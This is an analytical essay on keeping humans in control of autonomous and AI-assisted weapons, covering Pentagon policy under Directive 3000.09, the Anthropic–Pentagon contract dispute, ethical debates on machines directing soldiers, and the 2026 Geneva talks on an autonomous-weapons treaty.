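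In July 2026, an Anduril YFQ-44A drone wingman fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command stressed that the test kept "human oversight for weapon release". It is unclear from the short announcement whether oversight meant approving the release or supervising it.

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a swarm commander because the pilot must also fly an aircraft and avoid an enemy. Suppose a pilot can give a quarter of their time to drone wingmen, each drone requests permission to fire every five minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The pilot then has 75 seconds in every five minutes, enough for three drones. But requests tend to come together at the start of a fight. If all three arrive at once, the last drone waits 40 seconds, during which two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close by 24 kilometres. An order like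 "live, live, die" saves time by settling three targets at once, provided the pilot already knows what all three are.

Anduril's smaller armed drone, the Altius, raises the same problem in a milder form. Its operators reportedly approve each attack. If one operator launches 20 of them and each finds a possible target within a few minutes, two-minute checks would take 40 minutes in total. As loitering munitions, the drones can circle while they wait, but only as long as their batteries last and the targets stay put. The Altius could plausibly carry out the whole attack by itself, so an army short of operators would be tempted to let it.

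### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants many more such machines. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the American military. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command would combine buying equipment with using it, so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly as a war changes. Each military department is also introducing career paths for specialists in autonomous systems.

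A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command and aims to have it working by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a memo of 30 November that sets a 7 January deadline for nominating the commander. The plan depends on legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

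The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces that can grow quickly. It does not cover who authorises strikes or how many armed machines one person may direct. The new career paths could help with both, since specialists who stay in the job would learn how their machines fail, as Hawley wanted for Patriot crews. But if the command buys drones faster than it trains people, each operator will have more drones to watch.

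### Centaurs or minotaurs

In all these plans, a person leads the team, as in Scharre's image of the centaur, which has a human head. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect machines to lead people in much of land and naval warfare. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine would do the thinking and people would do the physical work.

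Their main argument is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already combine data from drones, satellites and radios to pick out and rank targets. Robots still struggle with mud, rubble and stairs, and people have to load guns, repair engines and clear buildings. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and from where. An army that followed the same pattern would have soldiers carry and load the weapons while machines chose the targets and aimed.

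Sparrow and Henschke think machines could come to command soldiers without anyone deciding that they should. An AI assistant in a soldier's headset might begin by giving advice. If it sees more than the soldier does and is usually right, ignoring it puts the whole squad at risk, so its advice gradually becomes, in effect, an order. They suspect that the Phalanx and C-RAM already operate as minotaurs, teams in which a machine directs humans, because their operators are unlikely to contradict the computer.

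That last step stretches the idea. A C-RAM operator who approves every shot may be a poor check, but the computer does not send them anywhere, and they can still refuse. Maven comes closer to fitting the idea, because it proposed a unit for each target in Iran. The claim about robots may also not hold for as long as the argument requires. Ukraine has reportedly captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, so the human body may not remain indispensable.

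#### The ethics of taking orders from a machine

Sparrow and Henschke find strong moral reasons in favour of minotaurs, teams in which machines direct humans. If such teams attack their own side less often and lose fewer soldiers, a commander who refuses to use them accepts avoidable deaths. They also consider two objections, Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a tool and the idea that people subject to arbitrary power are not free. A machine cannot respect a soldier or account for itself as a fellow citizen could.

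They concede that both objections also apply to human generals, who send soldiers to die for purposes the soldiers did not choose. This leaves the intuition that a machine should not have the authority to send people to their deaths. They also point out that anyone who wants to forbid machines from telling people what to do would struggle to explain how it could be right for machines to kill them.

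#### Scharre's answer and the ground in between

Scharre discussed the disagreement with Sparrow on a US Army War College podcast in 2023. His earlier work contains much of an answer. He blames poor training and military culture when operators are in the loop in name only, and armies can correct both. He also gives people a fail-safe role, which does not require them to be smarter than the machine.

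This argument works against the minotaur thesis when people have time, as most planners of air strikes do. It is weaker in a fast fight, where, as Scharre concedes in his remarks on chess, people may add nothing. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether armies will slow down enough to avoid rushing their operators than about what happens to operators who are rushed. Sparrow and Henschke expect competition to keep armies from slowing down.

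They also offer a middle position, calling the contrast overdrawn because a team may leave some tasks to people and others to machines, and because the answer depends on where the team's boundary is drawn. A squad that follows an AI's directions looks like a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the AI, the larger unit looks like a centaur. That describes the formal chain of command, but whether the arrangement protects anyone depends on whether the officer sees the AI's orders before the squad acts on them.

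Another compromise is to shift tasks between the operator and the machines as the operator's workload changes. The algorithm from the OFFSET exercise had earlier controlled an experimental system that took over tasks when a person was overloaded and handed them back later, which improved performance in a simulated flight task. An armed version could take over navigation and battery changes but always leave the decision to fire to the person. If it also took over firing, the person would lose control when the most targets were appearing.

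### Moral injury

People who lose control of a decision may still feel responsible for it. Psychologists call the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs "moral injury". The Australian researcher Kate Devitt argues that armies can inflict it on decent soldiers by putting them in human-machine teams where they cannot make proper decisions. She draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

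An operator directing ten drones may approve a group of ten targets that includes a family's car, or notice a mistaken attack two seconds too late to stop it. If an inquiry concludes that nobody in their place would have caught the mistake, this might not comfort them much. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels something about it that no bystander does.

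An operator who sees only symbols on a map and believes that the software made the choice may instead feel very little. Devitt also considers this detachment dangerous, because an operator who does not feel responsible has less reason to check the software's choice.

There is little evidence on which reaction is more common. A 2014 survey of more than 1,000 US Air Force drone operators found that about 4% had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But those crews controlled their aircraft directly and often watched the same people for days. They also answered questions about trauma, which overlaps with moral injury but is not the same. Comparing these crews with people who supervise automatic attacks would show whether less control reduces or increases distress.

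Even before that study is done, armies can stop blaming operators for checks they had no time to make. A log of what each operator saw, how many other requests were waiting and how many seconds the operator had would help investigators tell whether the operator was careless or overloaded. They could also use it to identify a commander who had assigned ten drones to one person.

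## What policy and international talks require of people

No American rule limits how many armed drones a commander may assign to one person. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, though diplomats have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014. The general laws of war apply to every weapon.

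### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive does not require a person in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The duty to allow for human judgment falls mainly on a weapon's designers, and a commander can exercise that judgment entirely before launch.

The more concrete demands are about testing and design. The Department of Defense requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. If engineers change the software after the weapon enters service, testers must check that its safety features still work.

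The controls must show operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot director whose order to bring launchers to "ready" released a missile in 2003 lacked this information. The armed services must also certify that operators have had training.

None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials who badly need a weapon can therefore accept more risk without breaking the rules.

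### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, intended targets or surroundings requires a new review.

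Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment. A Phalanx that fires automatically at missiles does not need the review, but a robotic machine gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base does.

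The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the testing rules and the requirement to allow for human judgment still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of defence legislation from the U.S. Congress, requires the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers.

It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. The military service that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it, so that service first judges whether the weapon needs a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. Officials "repeatedly declined" to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*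 (2023). The silence may mean that no weapon had needed a review, or that the reviews were secret.

Noah Tan, in Just Security, interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though he notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Readers cannot confirm this from the text, because it allows officials to approve such a weapon without announcing it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some senior American leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

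### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, but the Pentagon has apparently not published the update. After the update, the defence secretary must review the directive every year, and CSIS notes that it has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so part of the policy on military AI will stay secret.

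The update has to fit the memorandum's general policy, under which military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. On a strict reading, a weapon that cannot contact its operator would not be controllable. But an official could argue that correcting the software before the next launch is enough. The memorandum does not require a person to approve attacks.

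A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the use of human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision's effect would depend on how the law defines authority. For example, a commander who launches a Harpy has authority over the attack, even though nobody chooses which radar it hits.

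### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and a supplier openly disputed what the Pentagon may do with AI. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks, accepted most military work but refused to support fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule them out permanently, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military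 could carry out.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

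The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Claude ranked targets within Maven during it. Anthropic's two limits did not rule this out, because people approved the targets. A contract that bans only fully autonomous weapons sets no minimum time for a person to look at each target.

Other companies accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of Trump's order. The contract language it published allows all lawful purposes, but bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to these policies as they stood when it signed, so weakening the directive later would not loosen the limit. But the clause does not require human approval of each attack, because the 2023 directive does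 not require it.

OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on the weapons. That makes them unsuitable for steering a drone that has lost its link, but a model in a data centre could still assign targets to drones that are connected. Google reportedly agreed in April to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the AI is not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions.

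In its June memorandum, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. It told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

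The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not software suppliers, should make the rules of war. But the government's directive doesn't specify how much human involvement is required, so Anthropic's contract set a firmer limit. Amodei's doubts about reliability also fit the evidence on how recognition software behaves in unfamiliar conditions, although that evidence comes mostly from image detectors and we can infer little from it about language models.

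### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It is as vague as the American phrase but differs from it in two important ways.

The first distinction is between control and judgment. A frightened soldier with a rifle fully controls the weapon but may use very poor judgment. A commander who studies an area for a week before launching a Harpy may use excellent judgment, even though the drone cannot be controlled after launch. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that the aim should be to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that automation can sometimes do this better than manual control. This is plausible for homing missiles, which miss less often than unguided ones, but less so when the commander's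 intention depends on something the weapon cannot detect, such as whether a building is still a barracks.

The second difference is that "meaningful" implies a minimum level of control that applies in every situation. The "appropriate" level can be very low if time is short or the communications link is down, and the military that wants to use the weapon decides what is appropriate.

#### Tracking and tracing

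The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to press a button during an attack. **Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. **Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for the result.

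A Phalanx in automatic mode on a warship far from land meets the tracking condition fairly well. Its captain wants to destroy missiles and spare friendly ships and aircraft. The gun responds to speed and direction, which distinguish missiles from most other objects at sea. It spares friendly aircraft only to the extent that the crew has marked out where they fly. On the El Paso in 1989, the gun failed the tracking condition because it did not respond at all to the ship behind the falling wreckage. The gun meets the tracing condition if the captain who switches it on knows what it might mistake for a missile.

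A Harpy drone over a town fails the tracking condition because it responds only to a radar's signal, while its commander has good reason not to attack a radar beside a full hospital or one whose crew has surrendered. It might meet the condition in an empty desert, where those reasons would rarely arise. It can meet the tracing condition in both places, since the commander may fully understand the drone. Someone can therefore be fully responsible for an attack that was not under meaningful human control.

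#### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a more practical rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). By default, a person would either select the target unaided or choose among targets that a program suggests. These are the two strictest levels of human control on a scale based on Sharkey's. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons, targets and surroundings.

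The obvious exception is missile defence in which a person can veto the shot. A Phalanx could qualify at sea in wartime, though perhaps not in a busy port. A Harpy is at the bottom of the scale, so it would be forbidden unless states made an exception for it. Adding a radio link and a request for approval would raise it to the third level, which is still below the default.

| Test | Phalanx in automatic mode at sea | A weapon like the Harpy over a town |
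|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior review, which could approve it |
| Tracking | Largely met if the crew has marked out friendly traffic | Not met |
| Tracing | Met if whoever switches it on understands it | Met if whoever launches it understands it |
| Strict control by default | Allowed if states agree on an exception | Forbidden unless states agree on an exception |

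Tracking comes closest to addressing what people worry about, but it is hard to inspect because somebody would have to list the reasons that matter and test whether the weapon responds to each one. The strict default is easier to write into a treaty, but governments would have to agree on the exceptions, and an approval given in 20 seconds can look the same on paper as a careful one.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

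In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, a rule against use where civilians are present, and human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. A Phalanx at sea could meet these requirements, but a Harpy would probably not meet the supervision requirement, even where no civilians are present.

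The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons include Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. Most favour banning weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and restricting the others. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The vote overstates support for binding rules, since countries could back talks without backing a treaty.

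Britain has long taken a middle position. Its 2022 defence AI policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but the government has argued that existing law is sufficient. The phrase is close to the American one. Human involvement can also take place when engineers set a weapon's limits, so the policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

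China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only for a narrow category of weapons. Its 2022 paper listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, then the Harpy, which does not learn, and almost any other weapon an army would want to buy are acceptable.

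Russia opposes a binding treaty and argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It accepts that people should control weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It has also objected to "meaningful human control" as a vague term that politicises the discussion. Its position on human control is close to that of the United States.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because machines cannot be accountable.

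An expert group has since worked on a draft for a possible agreement. The 2025 version covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines both camps' terms, and listed limits on targets, duration and area as ways to achieve this. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the group adopted a heavily weakened report in September 2026 after American and Russian objections.

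That left the main decision to a review conference on 16–20 November, where states would consider what could form the basis of a future agreement, as Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, wrote beforehand. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed before the conference finally ended on Saturday morning:

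| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
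| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. That decision will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again.

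Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get clearer rules, but those rules would not bind the United States and Russia, which have declined to join either ban. A treaty might still influence suppliers and allies. It would have to be strict enough to matter, but if it did not allow missile defence, many countries that own guns like the Phalanx would stay out.

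Even a strong version of the 2025 draft would not have applied to a target list that a person approves after 20 seconds, because the draft covered weapons that attack without human intervention. The use of Lavender, and of Maven in the strikes on Iran, would have remained subject only to the general duty to verify targets and take precautions.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

The Geneva principle that humans remain responsible does not specify which human. When a person and a machine share control, the people who might be responsible include the engineers, the officials who approved the weapon, the commander who deployed it and the operator.

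Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, no matter which person or program made the mistake. It owes compensation if a strike breaks the law, but victims can rarely force a foreign government to pay. No officer faces punishment merely because the state is liable.

Criminal law is harder to apply. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An operator who honestly believes a false identification is usually not a war criminal, and neither is an engineer whose tests missed a fault. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but this rule does not fit a weapon's malfunction well because a machine cannot commit a crime.

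The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible. Ordinary accidents of war also often end without a conviction, which supports Heller's view that critics exaggerate the problem. Shared control can add to the problem by dividing knowledge among several people. The analyst may know that a record is old, the engineer may know what the software overlooks and the operator may know how little time there was, but nobody knows enough to be guilty.

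#### Blaming the nearest person

Blame still tends to fall on a person, often the operator, whose position Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Blaming the operator, she notes, protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation. They made serious errors, but the airline and the designers had helped create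 the conditions for those errors.

The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 fits her argument well. Under the tracing condition, he was the wrong person to hold responsible because he did not understand what the system would do. The people who introduced the procedure without making sure that crews understood it bore more responsibility.

Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how common it is. After the Minab strike, early reports blamed Claude, while later ones pointed to old records and the staff who had failed to update them. Some operators also deserve blame even when a machine was involved. Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain did, despite his faulty equipment.

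A fairer inquiry would examine what each person knew and could have changed. An operator who ignores a clear warning should answer for it, but if a commander set a pace that left the operator no time to check, the commander should answer for that. Officials who approved a weapon without testing it in snow should be held responsible if it fails there. The Department of Defense already requires weapons to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, which would help investigators reconstruct these decisions. But the department's directive places a duty of "appropriate care" only on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, not on the engineers or analysts whose mistakes they may act on.
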